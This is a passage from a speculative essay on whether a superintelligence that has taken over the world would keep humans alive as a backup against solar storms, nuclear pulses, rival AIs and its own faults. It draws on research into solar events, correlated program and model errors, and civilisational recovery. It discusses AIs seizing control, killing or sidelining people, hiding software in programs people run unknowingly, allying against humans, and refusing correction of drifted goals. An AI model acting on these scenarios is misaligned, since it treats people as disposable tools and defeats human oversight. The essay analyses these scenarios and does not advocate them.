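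Tree rings and ice cores reveal a different kind of solar event. In 2012 researchers found a sharp rise in radioactive carbon in a Japanese cedar ring from the year 775, caused by a burst of solar particles so intense that it changed the chemistry of the atmosphere. *Linking Solar Magnetism, Extreme Solar Particle Events and Stellar Superflares* (Vasilyev, Krivova and Usoskin, 2026) counts seven such events and two candidates over the past 15,000 years, and estimates that they occur about once every 1,500 years on average. The particles had a similar range of energies to those in strong modern events, but there were about a hundred times as many.

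Nobody at the time seems to have noticed, because the Earth's atmosphere and magnetic field protect people on the ground. Today, the same event could destroy most of the world's spacecraft at once, except possibly those in low orbits near the equator. This is the natural disaster that best fits premise 2, since it destroys machines and leaves people unhurt. But it destroys machines mainly in space, so an AI that kept most of its computers on the ground would still have them.

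Vasilyev, Reinhold and colleagues (2024), in *Sun-like stars produce superflares roughly once per century*, studied other stars to find out whether the Sun could produce much worse flares. In data from the Kepler space telescope, they found 2,889 superflares among 56,450 stars with roughly the Sun's temperature and brightness. They calculated that such a star produces a flare of more than 10³⁴ ergs about once a century. A flare that size has more than ten times the energy of any solar flare in the roughly sixty years of the space age. The lack of a solar superflare in that time proves little, because if they came at random once a century, there would still be a slightly better than even chance of seeing none in any given sixty years.

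There are better reasons to doubt that the result applies to the Sun. The stars that flare may differ from the Sun in some way the researchers didn't screen for, and about 30 percent of them have a companion star that could be producing or triggering the flares. A rate of one a century would also mean about 120 superflares in the past 12,000 years, but tree rings and ice cores show only a handful of extreme particle events. The researchers suggest superflares might rarely come with such events.

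Other methods give very different rates. An earlier study of the Kepler stars found about one superflare every 6,000 years, and an extrapolation from the Sun's own X-ray flares gives fewer than one every million years. The 2026 review favors the higher rate because it comes from stars more like the Sun, but warns against comparing it directly with the X-ray estimate.

Even if the Sun produced a superflare every century, it wouldn't necessarily cause a disaster for power grids each time. A flare is a burst of light and other radiation, but the currents that threaten grids come from the cloud of gas that may follow it. Simulations of active stars suggest that strong magnetic fields can hold that cloud back.

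### Today's grids and data centres

Recent assessments forecast that a severe solar storm would be expensive, but none forecasts the end of industrial civilisation. In the national model that Verma and colleagues build on, a storm of a size expected once in 250 years would cut off power to about 5.1 million people in the United States, or roughly 1.5 percent of the population, and cost $1.81 billion a day. According to the science writer Aaron Sidder, the same model's figures for a 100-year storm are 3.5 million people and $1.22 billion a day.

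Verma and colleagues apply the model to Virginia, which has an unusually large number of data centres. They estimate that 339,000 people would be at risk of losing power in a 100-year storm and 535,000 in a 250-year storm, out of a population of nearly nine million. These figures are probably too low for the first few hours, because the model covers only transformers that overheat. It leaves out voltage collapse, as happened in Quebec, and failures that spread across the grid. An earlier study considered blackouts affecting between 8 and 66 percent of Americans, but its authors chose those areas as scenarios rather than deriving them from the physics of a storm.

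In 2025, the British government put the chance of a severe space weather event within five years at 5 to 25 percent. According to the National Audit Office's *The UK’s resilience to severe space weather* (2026), the government's reasonable worst case involves power cuts of up to a day in some areas where the system trips, and of several months where transformers are damaged. Even then, an AI with data centres across the world would still have power in most places, particularly as Hapgood and colleagues report growing evidence that each burst of intense current covers a few hundred kilometres at most. But a storm can produce many bursts in different places, so several regions could lose power during the same few days.

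Less is known about the direct effect on computers. The insurance market Lloyd's warns that an extreme storm could corrupt data and cause memory faults in data centres. The National Audit Office says that solar particles can damage microelectronics and that smaller chips are generally thought to be at greater risk, but that the scale of the problem is uncertain. It cites a case from November 2025, when airlines grounded around 6,000 aircraft for repairs after a computer malfunction made one lose height. The manufacturer blamed solar radiation.

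The Uptime Institute (2024), which advises data-centre operators, says that operators reportedly did not need to take emergency measures during the solar storms of 2024. It adds that nobody fully understands how the Earth's magnetic field, the soil and infrastructure interact. That uncertainty gives an AI a reason to be careful, though it could probably learn more from better measurements than from keeping a small group of engineers alive.

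### AI chips in orbit

Companies have begun to consider putting AI data centres in space, where a solar particle event would do the most harm. Google's *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports a test in which researchers put a Trillium TPU, one of the company's AI chips, in a proton beam. They expected a well-shielded chip in orbit to receive about 150 rads (a unit of radiation dose) a year, or about 750 over a five-year mission. The chip's memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rads. The other tests still ran correctly at 15,000 rads, the highest dose the researchers tried.

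The chip was more prone to silent errors, in which a computer gives a wrong answer without reporting a fault. These occurred about once every 17 rads of radiation, or roughly nine times a year in the expected orbit. The researchers thought this was probably acceptable for running an AI model, but said the effect on training needed further study.

These results suggest that ordinary AI chips are tougher than one might expect, but they don't show whether the chips would survive a repeat of the 775 event. Such an event can bring more solar particles than a thousand years of normal activity. The dose it would deliver can't be estimated by multiplying the annual dose by a thousand, because much of the normal dose in orbit comes from sources other than solar particles. Google's planned orbit also passes near the poles, where the Earth's magnetic field offers less protection.

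Engineers can make chips that resist radiation better than ordinary ones. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rejects them for commercial AI in orbit because they are expensive, slower and several generations behind. These drawbacks are serious for a company selling computing power but matter much less for an emergency backup. An AI might accept a slow backup that could survive the storm and build faster chips later.

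### The pulse from a nuclear explosion

The most distinctive part of a nuclear weapon's electromagnetic pulse works differently from a solar storm. When a weapon explodes high above the atmosphere, its gamma rays knock electrons off molecules in the air below. As the electrons curve through the Earth's magnetic field, they give off an intense burst of radio waves that lasts less than a millionth of a second.

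Engineers commonly plan for the fast pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion to peak at 50,000 volts per metre, which is 2.5 million times the 20 volts per kilometre of an extreme solar storm. A solar storm needs a very long wire to do damage, but the fast pulse can put a harmful voltage on the wiring inside a building and destroy the electronics attached to it. A slower pulse follows and threatens the grid in much the same way as a solar storm.

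The pulse can also reach a long way. In 1962 the United States exploded a weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime, and streetlights went out in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometres away. An explosion at that height is above the horizon for everything within about 2,200 kilometres, so a single weapon could affect much of a continent. The pulse would do no direct harm to most people on the ground, so this appears to be the kind of event in which humanity could serve as a backup.

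But it is easy to protect small amounts of equipment from an electromagnetic pulse. A continuous metal enclosure keeps the pulse out if filters or surge protectors guard every cable that enters it, and armed forces already protect some of their command posts this way. An unplugged computer in a sealed metal box doesn't need filters, because no cables enter the box. To disable all of an AI's computers, an attacker would need weapons over every continent, and the attack would still fail if the AI had shielded any of its computers.

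Someone would also have to launch the weapons. An AI that had taken control of the world would presumably have secured them already, so the most likely attacker would be a rival AI.

### People in a long blackout

People would survive the solar storm or the pulse itself, but they might not survive the loss of power that followed. Cities need electricity to pump water and treat sewage. Without it, fridges warm up, petrol pumps stop and hospitals depend on generators that run out of fuel. Factories that make medicines and fertiliser need power too. In a blackout lasting months, the main dangers would be hunger, disease and a lack of clean water.

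There is very little evidence on how many people would die, because no continent has ever had such a blackout. After Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's grid in 2017, some people waited most of a year for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in about the first six months, or about 0.1 percent of the population. But that figure includes deaths from the storm's other damage, and Puerto Rico could get food, fuel and repair crews from elsewhere. If all of North America lost power, much less help would be available.

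At the other extreme, people often repeat a claim that 90 percent of Americans would die within a year. It became prominent after a 2008 congressional hearing at which a congressman described a novel where this happened. William Graham, who chaired a commission on electromagnetic pulse, thought the figure was in a plausible range because perhaps 30 million people could live in a basically rural economy. He was roughly guessing how many people the land could support without modern infrastructure, and did not account for how much of the grid would fail, how fast engineers could repair it or what other countries would send.

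Premise 2 of the backup argument can hold even if the death toll is high. If a worldwide blackout somehow killed 90 percent of humanity, over 800 million people would still be alive. Hundreds of millions of people already live without electricity, and many grow much of their own food, so extinction from a loss of power seems very unlikely.

But that reassurance applies to humanity as it is today, and a superintelligence might keep far fewer people as a backup. Making them depend on the AI for everything, as A. Nobody suggests, would be a mistake from an engineer's point of view, because it creates a coupling factor. If the AI runs the farms and the water supply, a disaster that stops the AI also cuts off their food and water. A useful backup population would have to be able to feed itself without the AI, which would perhaps make it less obedient.

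A computer stored in a disused mine needs no food and can stay switched off until a solar storm passes. Its batteries and some of its other parts will deteriorate over the years, but much more slowly than a person would starve. Something has to turn it back on and supply it with power, so the AI would also need to store a generator and probably some robots. If it did, the machines in the mine would be in a much better position than people in a city without water.

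### Which disasters would stop only the machines

Which disasters would harm people and which would harm machines depends on whether the machines are today's or belong to a self-sufficient AI that has had years to prepare.

| Disaster | People | Today's machines | A prepared AI's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe geomagnetic storm | Unhurt at first, at risk if the power stays off | Regional blackouts and some ruined transformers | A short shutdown and some repairs |
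| Extreme solar particle event | Unhurt on the ground | Most satellites lost | Losses in space, little damage underground |
| High-altitude nuclear explosion | Mostly unhurt at first, at risk if the power stays off | Damage to electronics and grids across a continent | Exposed equipment lost, shielded stores intact |
| Deadly pandemic | Many die | Failures as workers fall ill or stay at home | No direct effect |
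| Worldwide crop failure | Many starve | Failures as society breaks down | Little effect, except on solar power if dust or smoke blocks the sun |
| Very large asteroid impact | Most or all die | Widespread destruction | Deep or distant sites may survive |

Today, a worldwide disaster of any of these kinds could stop both people and machines, because each depends on the other. Self-sufficient machines would no longer need people, so they would survive pandemics and crop failures that people might not. The backup argument instead depends on disasters that people would survive and machines would not.

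Geomagnetic storms are the best-known events that might harm only machines, but they are among the easiest to prepare for. Forecasters can warn of a storm 18 hours to four days ahead, though they can estimate its strength accurately only about half an hour before it arrives. Grid operators hesitate to cut off millions of customers for what may be a false alarm, but an AI with no customers could disconnect its most vulnerable transformers whenever a large storm was forecast and lose a day or two of work.

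Even modest precautions seem to help a great deal. *Preparing for the Next Carrington* (2026) cites an estimate that a once-in-a-century storm would cost Britain £15.9 billion without preparation, but only £0.9 billion with better forecasts and a tougher grid. Since 2003 the company that runs the transmission network in England and Wales has required new transformers to be highly resistant to storm currents. People prepare for storms with limited budgets and many other things to worry about. A superintelligence could also generate power next to its data centres and so avoid many of the long lines that make a grid vulnerable.

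An AI could still make mistakes when protecting a power grid from a solar storm. Verma and colleagues tested three methods of temporarily splitting up Virginia's grid during a storm, and only one was worth its cost in every scenario. Disconnecting one line can push dangerous currents into another part of the network. But storms large enough to reveal such problems come every few decades, so an AI that lasted for centuries would get repeated practice.

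Extreme solar particle events are rare, but an AI planning for the next million years should expect several hundred of them. The Earth's magnetic field would also weaken several times in that period, for a few thousand years each time, which would make the effects of these events much worse. If the AI had moved nearly everything into orbit, one event might cripple it while people on the ground carried on as normal. This is probably the natural scenario that best supports the backup argument, but the AI could avoid it by leaving some equipment on the Earth or burying it on the Moon. The Moon has no atmosphere or magnetic field to stop the particles, but most of their effects on lunar rock are confined to the top few centimetres.

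The two strongest solar particle events in 15,000 years were nearly the same size, which Vasilyev and colleagues think is likely the upper limit. If so, an AI could build its shelters to withstand the worst case with some margin.

Some risk would remain, because every shelter might have the same undiscovered flaw. If the AI used one design of surge protector everywhere and it didn't work, a pulse could reach all of its shielded computers at once. People would then be a useful backup because they don't depend on surge protectors. But the pulse would have to reach every site, including those on other continents, as well as any equipment the AI had left unplugged. A fault in the AI's software could spread to every site without a solar storm.

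## Rival AI systems and faults within the AI

A rival AI would be harder to prepare for than a solar storm, partly because it would adapt to the first AI's defences. The rival could study those defences, look for a weakness shared by every copy of the first AI, and choose when to attack. The first AI might also disable itself by spreading a faulty update, or its goals might gradually change. These failures need not physically harm anyone, so they could satisfy both premise 1, that the AI may fail despite its precautions, and premise 2, that people may survive the failure.

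### An attack that spares people

If a rival broke into the AI's data centres and corrupted every copy in a few seconds, people would be unhurt because they don't run on software. A. Nobody's essay about war between AIs argues that an AI would be easier to destroy than humanity. Killing everybody would take physical force on every continent, followed by a long watch for survivors in bunkers. Destroying an AI might take one cyberattack and raids on a few data centres, power sources and offline backups. Human researchers might see only an unexplained failure and start building a replacement. If so, a war between AIs could stop shielded computers everywhere without hurting the people nearby, which a solar storm probably can't do.

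A real attack might do wider damage. Nobody expects the attacker to send drones and hacked industrial robots against computers it can't reach over a network, but it might cut the power, which people need for water and food.

A. Nobody expects people to have only a short time to rebuild anything. In the essay, the attacking AI waits until it can reach every backup, strikes, and later kills people because they could build another rival. The essay is openly speculative and too confident that war is coming. A. Nobody argues that a single AI determined to destroy the others would force them all to strike first, but they might instead join forces against it or hide enough copies to retaliate. The point about backups is stronger, since an attacker would look for anything that could undo its victory.

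People would be harder to hide from a rival AI than a computer, which can sit switched off in a mine, because a population that feeds itself needs fields, water and houses. A rival that could find every hidden computer would almost certainly find the people too, and if it missed a computer, the defeated AI might not need them. Their one advantage is that they carry no copy of the AI's software, so they don't look like a backup, but a superintelligent rival could presumably work out what they might do later.

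### What the winner would do with people

Whether people could rebuild an AI that lost to a rival depends heavily on what the rival wants. If the rival wants the same land, energy and metals and cares no more about people than the loser did, it has the same reasons to get rid of them. If the backup argument is sound, the rival might keep some people alive as a backup for itself, but they would be under its control, and it is unlikely to let them rebuild its enemy. So even if every AI had a reason to keep people alive, no AI could count on them to rescue it from a rival that had defeated it.

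A rival that was friendly to people would protect them, so premise 2 would easily hold. But people would probably have little reason to help the losing AI, which had kept them only in case it broke down. They might even have helped the rival win. The losing AI could have prepared by raising some people to be loyal to it, or by hiding its software in a program that people would run unknowingly. But the friendly AI would be watching for such tricks and could warn people about what they were about to switch on.

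The third possibility is a rival that fears the return of the AI it defeated. It would target chip factories, technical libraries and engineers. The better people were at restoring the defeated AI, the more reason the rival would have to kill them. It might leave them alone if it was sure it had destroyed every record of that AI's software and goals, but without those records, people would probably build a different AI.

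The backup argument is stronger if both AIs lose. They might cripple each other, as two countries could with nuclear weapons, and leave nobody in charge. If enough people survived, they could then build another AI, though they might not want to restore either of the two that fought.

### Why the AIs might settle instead

Two superintelligences would presumably know that war is wasteful. Suppose they are fighting over resources worth 100 to whichever AI holds them all. Each has an even chance of winning, and the war would destroy 20, so each can expect 40 on average, half of the remaining 80. An equal split without a war would give each 50, and any split between 40–60 and 60–40 would leave both at least as well off as fighting.

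In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers the puzzle of why rational agents would ever fight. Clifton calls a conflict costly when everyone involved would have preferred some other outcome, and argues that great intelligence might not be enough to avoid one. The AI Safety Book, an online textbook, gives two standard reasons why bargaining fails. The parties may disagree about who would win a war or how much they would lose in it, and they may be unable to commit to a deal that one of them would later benefit from breaking.

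*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that both problems are especially likely between AIs and people, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the balance of power may shift. The same problems could arise between two AIs. If one AI is doubling its computing power every month and promises to respect a border, its neighbour may doubt that it will keep the promise after a few more doublings. The neighbour then has a reason to attack while it still can.

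AIs might be able to secure agreements with each other in ways that governments can't. They could inspect parts of each other's code, let a jointly built system enforce the agreement, or merge into a successor that pursued both AIs' goals. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* is more optimistic, arguing partly from examples in nature that power-seeking agents with different goals usually end up helping, avoiding or ignoring one another. These examples are weak evidence because few animals could exterminate a competitor even if they wanted to, and we mostly see the relationships that lasted.

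A settlement between AIs need not be good for people. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs with different goals would side with each other rather than let people play them off against one another. They could agree to divide the Earth between themselves and leave none for people. The more reliably AIs can reach agreements, the less often they will need people to rescue them after a war.

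Even an AI that expected its rivals to cheat would probably prefer, as insurance, hidden copies of itself to people. The copies could retaliate within minutes, which might deter an attack. Human engineers would be a much weaker deterrent because they may need decades to rebuild the AI.

### Faults that every copy shares

An AI can also fail even if nothing attacks it. Copying software protects it against the loss of a data centre, but any mistake in the software gets copied too. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Many couldn't run long enough to download the fix, so technicians had to go from machine to machine and delete a file by hand.

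This is a small, real example of people repairing computers that couldn't repair themselves. The technicians could help because they could work on the machines by hand and weren't vulnerable to the same software failure. But a robot running different software would have had the same advantages. Engineers also use a much simpler device called a watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts a computer when it stops responding. An AI could connect one to a stored copy of its last working version, and would then need people only if the timer or the copy also failed.

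Faults that leave the AI running are harder to deal with. If the AI rewrites the part of itself that decides whether a rewrite is safe, and the new version contains a mistake, that version may approve itself and then approve further mistakes. The AI could test each change on one copy and keep the old version as a fallback. That would catch most errors, but perhaps not one that appeared only in rare circumstances, years after the AI had replaced its older copies.

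The AI's goals might also change gradually. As a crude illustration, if each new version kept 99.9 percent of the previous version's goal, only about 37 percent of the original goal would remain after a thousand versions. If a paperclip maker slowly became a staple maker, the original AI would consider that nearly as bad as its own destruction, even if every machine still worked perfectly.

An early copy of the AI on a disk that nobody could alter would be a good defence against gradual changes in its goals. Later versions could compare themselves with the copy, which would be a better guide to the old goals than people, who never had them. But the copy would not help with a mistake that was in the AI from the beginning. To catch that, the AI would want a checker with a different design. The best reason for it to keep people alive is that they could be that checker, provided that their mistakes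 are different from the AI's.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers once hoped to get this kind of protection by having several teams write the same program separately. The programs would run side by side and vote on the answer. If their mistakes were independent, the programs would very rarely fail together.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the idea with students at two American universities. The students wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss their work, and each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million randomly generated cases.

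The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two cases in which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number of joint failures expected if the programs had failed independently, so joint failures were about ten times as common as expected.

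About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, several students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them and looking for zero degrees. They forgot that the points also lie on a line when the angle is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of the problem might be harder for everyone, or that the shared faults might reflect "typical human misconceptions" which ordinary testing doesn't catch.

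Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied one small program and that the method might still be useful. Some of the method's advocates attacked the study anyway, and the two replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed the study.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed on the same case in 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake, again geometrical, was to draw the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Programs from different companies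 and in different languages made this mistake.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three. But more than half of the original average came from one very bad program, which the other two members of a group could usually outvote. If two members shared the geometrical mistake, they outvoted the correct one, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

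An AI that built a varied set of backup AIs could therefore expect some protection, but less than if their failures were independent. It would also have to tell each backup what it wanted. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. An ambiguous statement of the AI's goal could mislead every backup, and people might misread it too.

### Correlated errors in language models

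Different language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend across 130 models.

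This can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a modest benefit in programming, where combining five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That was less than half the gain they would have expected if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions came from one model, the gain was less than a third of what they would have expected.

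These models learned from much of the same text, and their makers use similar methods. A superintelligence could make its backups more different. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers work out how several parts could fail together and change the designs to prevent it, rather than relying on chance.

The AI could never be certain that its varied backups didn't share some fatal flaw. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent when the required reliability is extremely high, because the failures that matter are too rare to show up in any practical number of tests. This uncertainty might give the AI a reason to keep people alive as another backup.

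### Whether people make the same mistakes

People wrote most of the text that today's models learned from, so human errors may not be independent of the models' errors either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. On questions from before ChatGPT's release, people and the models were most biased on largely the same topics. Spiro suggests that the models inherited human biases, though the comparison covers only five topics and the resemblance disappeared in later questions.

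The combined human forecast was also much more accurate than any model's. People's individual errors differ enough that many cancel out, which gives a large and varied crowd an advantage over a collection of similar AIs. A few people with the same upbringing and teachers might not have that advantage.

Experiments on reasoning have found more direct similarities between human and AI errors. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. They looked for short programs that reproduced the wrong answers, and found them for about half of those answers. Both people and AI models tended to settle on rules that were too simple or that fitted only some of the examples.

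Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave everyday problems to 142 people and 46 language models. In one problem, a bowl of soup is on a table and somebody turns on the stove. The soup will get colder, because it isn't on the stove, but people and models often say it will get warmer. Overall, people were right 71 percent of the time. The best models did much better, with one reaching 90 percent, and their answers were less like people's.

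A superintelligence might continue that trend, particularly if it learned mainly from its own experiments. It would then have few human errors left, and people's mistakes might be almost independent of its own. To correct the AI, people would still have to be right in at least some of the cases where it was wrong, and know which cases those were. Independence alone doesn't ensure this, since the errors in random guesses would be independent of the AI's too.

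### Whether people could find the fault

Some faults would be obvious, such as a factory that had stopped or was making staples. The blunders in the Go program that Miller and Turchin describe were also easy to recognise, because Go has clear rules and a winner. A superintelligence's thousand-year plan has neither, so a step that looked foolish to people might be a mistake or something they didn't understand.

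*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines cases in which existing AI models give the same wrong answer every time. Larger models make fewer inconsistent errors, but consistent errors stay about as common or increase, and standard methods detect them poorly. Using a second model as a checker improved detection considerably. This supports checking an AI with a different kind of mind, but the checker here was another AI rather than a human.

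In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. A faulty superintelligence could presumably produce long, formal and well-referenced explanations of why nothing was wrong. People might do better with tools for inspecting its workings, but those tools would probably have to be AIs themselves, and someone would have to check them too.

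Finding the fault wouldn't be enough if the AI refused to let anyone correct it. A paperclip maker that had become a staple maker would see a return to paperclips as a disaster, just as the original AI would have seen the change to staples. It might keep people as a backup for making staples, but it wouldn't let them restore its old goal.

The original AI could foresee this and give people control in advance. It might build a power supply that shut down unless people approved the AI's work every year. This would help only if no later version could remove this control. But people could then also shut down an AI that was working as intended.

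People who noticed that the AI had switched from caring only about paperclips to caring only about staples would also have to want to switch it back. If they had the power to replace either version, they would have strong reason to build an AI that cared about people instead.

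## Whether survivors could and would rebuild the same AI

People who shut down a faulty AI might still have power stations and computers, but survivors of a larger disaster might have neither. Premise 3 of the backup argument is that these survivors, or their descendants, could still produce another AI, and premise 4 is that the new AI would have the old one's goals. Some evidence supports premise 3, at least if the old AI can wait thousands of years, but premise 4 is much harder to defend.

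### How long recovery might take

Some places have recovered quickly from disasters. A video script about collapse by A Happier World cites Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb killed around 140,000 people. Water pumps and a limited rail service were working again within days, and the population was back to its old level within a decade. But after Rome's decline in the fifth century, its population didn't pass its ancient peak until the 1930s. Hiroshima also could get help from the rest of Japan, and no collapse in history has killed more than 20 percent of the world's population.

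Luisa Rodriguez tried to estimate how long recovery would take after a far worse collapse that left people living as hunter-gatherers. She expects farming to return within years if the climate is suitable, because people in several parts of the world began farming independently after the last ice age. Industry is harder to predict, since the industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think the Roman Empire and Song China came close to industrializing, while others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap energy, high wages and a culture of invention.

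Rodriguez assumes that the right conditions for an industrial revolution arise by chance. If Britain industrialised about when one should have expected, the average wait after the start of farming is around 10,000 years. If Britain was lucky, and only one history in ten would have produced an industrial revolution so soon, the average is about 90,000 years. She then estimates that survivors would industrialise 3 to 90 times faster because of what the old civilisation left them. That gives 100 to 3,700 years in the first case and 1,000 to 33,000 in the second.

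Most of this speed-up comes from institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method, which she thinks might make recovery five to ten times faster. She calls that figure very speculative. Without that factor, the others multiply to between about 0.5 and 9, so survivors might take longer than their ancestors did. She also gets her ranges by dividing the average waits by the speed-up, which leaves out most of the chance variation in when an industrial revolution happens.

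Rodriguez wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020 and posted it more than two years later, warning that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. By then she thought long-term stagnation was somewhat more likely than she had when writing it, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder for a very long time. One commenter was far more optimistic and expected survivors of most collapses to have twentieth-century technology within ten years.

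An AI that planned for the next billion years would lose little by waiting 10,000 years, which is only 0.001 percent of that time. The delay matters mainly because something else might kill the survivors first. Assuming a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, based on how long our genus has lasted, Rodriguez estimates a 97 to 99.99 percent chance that survivors would recover before going extinct. With a more cautious risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, based only on how long our species has lasted, the chance is 32 to 99 percent.

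Haydn Belfield, who wrote the book chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", reaches a similar conclusion. In a comment on the script by A Happier World, he says that a collapse with no recovery is unlikely but can't be ruled out. He thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. An AI that depended on a restart would have a similar concern about the next AI's goals.

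The more recent *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) models recovery by simulating ten imagined futures. In each, a civilisation develops for up to a thousand years. It collapses if it runs out of resources or a random disaster strikes, lies dormant, then starts again with some of its resources restored. In seven of the futures, it collapsed in every run. How fast it used up resources and how much it got back after a collapse usually made the most difference.

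The simulation can't show how long recovery would take, because Blanco and colleagues chose the length of the dormant period without historical data. They also count a civilisation as active whenever it has resources left, even if it can't make a computer. The share of technology that survived each collapse had almost no effect on their results, but it would matter a great deal to an AI waiting for people to rebuild it.

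A society could also recover without being useful to the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that recovery does not have to recreate today's institutions and technologies. Survivors with good farms, clean water and schools would have recovered by most people's standards, even if they never made another computer.

### Fuel and metal

Britain industrialised with coal that was easy to reach, and people have since burned much of the world's most accessible coal. A Happier World warns that 80 million survivors, about 1 percent of today's population, would find it extremely hard to industrialise without such coal. Rodriguez is less worried. In 2018 the North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons of coal, double what Britain produced in 1850. It is a surface mine, so survivors could reach the coal without particularly advanced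 technology.

Lewis Dartnell, an astrobiologist who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation, has considered whether people could do it without fossil fuels. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, he says concentrated sunlight can't easily reach the temperature of a blast furnace, so people would probably have to burn something. Charcoal is one option. Afflictor, summarising his essay, picks out wood gas as another but adds that Dartnell isn't completely reassured. Dartnell supervised Rodriguez's research, so their views aren't independent.

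These assessments start from the world as it is now. A superintelligence might run for centuries before it failed, and the survivors would inherit whatever it left behind. If it had burned the coal and cleared the forests, they would have a harder start than Dartnell imagines. But its ruins would contain a huge amount of refined metal, and as Rodriguez points out, survivors could melt down scrap before they learned to smelt ore. An AI that took the backup argument seriously could also leave them some coal.

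### What books leave out

Survivors would start with much more knowledge than their ancestors had. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries in the world. About 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and would be unlikely to take part in a nuclear war. Books can last for centuries in a dry climate. Objects left behind would help too. People took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement to make the first precise metal screw, but survivors might find one in a scrapyard.

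People can lose a skill even when the things made with it survive. Rodriguez notes that the Roman skill of building in concrete mostly disappeared until 1824, even though people could study the Pantheon. Alexander Rose of Long Now, which started the Manual for Civilization project, says that aqueducts are worthless without a society to maintain and understand them.

Small populations have particular trouble keeping skills. Most learners end up a little worse than their teacher, but in a large population a few end up better and can teach the next generation. A small population may have no such learners, so the skill gradually declines. This is called the Tasmanian effect, and Rodriguez expects survivors to lose some of their unwritten know-how because of it.

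Blanco and colleagues illustrate the problem with the difference between recognizing a bicycle and knowing how to ride one. They discuss "recovery kits", collections of essential knowledge for rebuilding, but warn that survivors might never find one or might take a long time to understand it. A superintelligence could presumably write a much better manual than people can, and could test it on people who had never seen a factory.

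### Restarting the chip factories

Computer chips may be the hardest part of an AI to replace. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee estimated that restarting the chip factories could take decades if the workers disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. Thousands of workers in Taiwan each know something specific, such as the settings that stop one machine from causing a particular problem, and their successors would have to rediscover all of it.

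Lee's figure is a guess, but he assumes generous conditions, with nearly everyone still alive, the machines undamaged and every other industry still running. After a disaster big enough to stop a superintelligence, people might have to restart the mines, the power grid and the chemical plants that supply a chip factory before the decades in Lee's guess could begin.

If companies train AI systems to do those jobs, as Cotra expects, fewer people will learn them. *Academia x Industry* (2026) describes a similar risk in chip design, where engineers remember why a design breaks a timing rule or how to work around a power problem in a particular generation of chips. According to the paper, colleagues used to absorb some of this knowledge through code reviews and mentoring. When AI does the work, this knowledge is lost unless someone has recorded it in a form the AI can use.

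Survivors could relearn the work by trial and error, which is roughly how people created the chip industry. Getting from the first transistor in 1947 to large language models took about seventy years. But a growing industrial economy paid for that work, and survivors would have to rebuild one first.

The AI might also have replaced the technology that people understood. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers what would happen if an AI took over a fully automated world and then stopped working. Its factories and specialised computers would be too advanced for people to operate or maintain without it. People would have to rebuild what they could with their own labour, and might fall back to primitive technology amid violent conflict. An AI that wanted them to do better could preserve some old human designs and tools simple enough for them to use.

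Premise 3 is therefore plausible for a large population with good records and plenty of time, but much less plausible for a few caretakers who have to build a new data centre before their food runs out.

### Why a new AI would probably want something else

Vinge expected people to build up to a singularity again, but that would help a paperclip-making AI only if the new AI also made paperclips. The new AI could instead fill the universe with happy people or staples.

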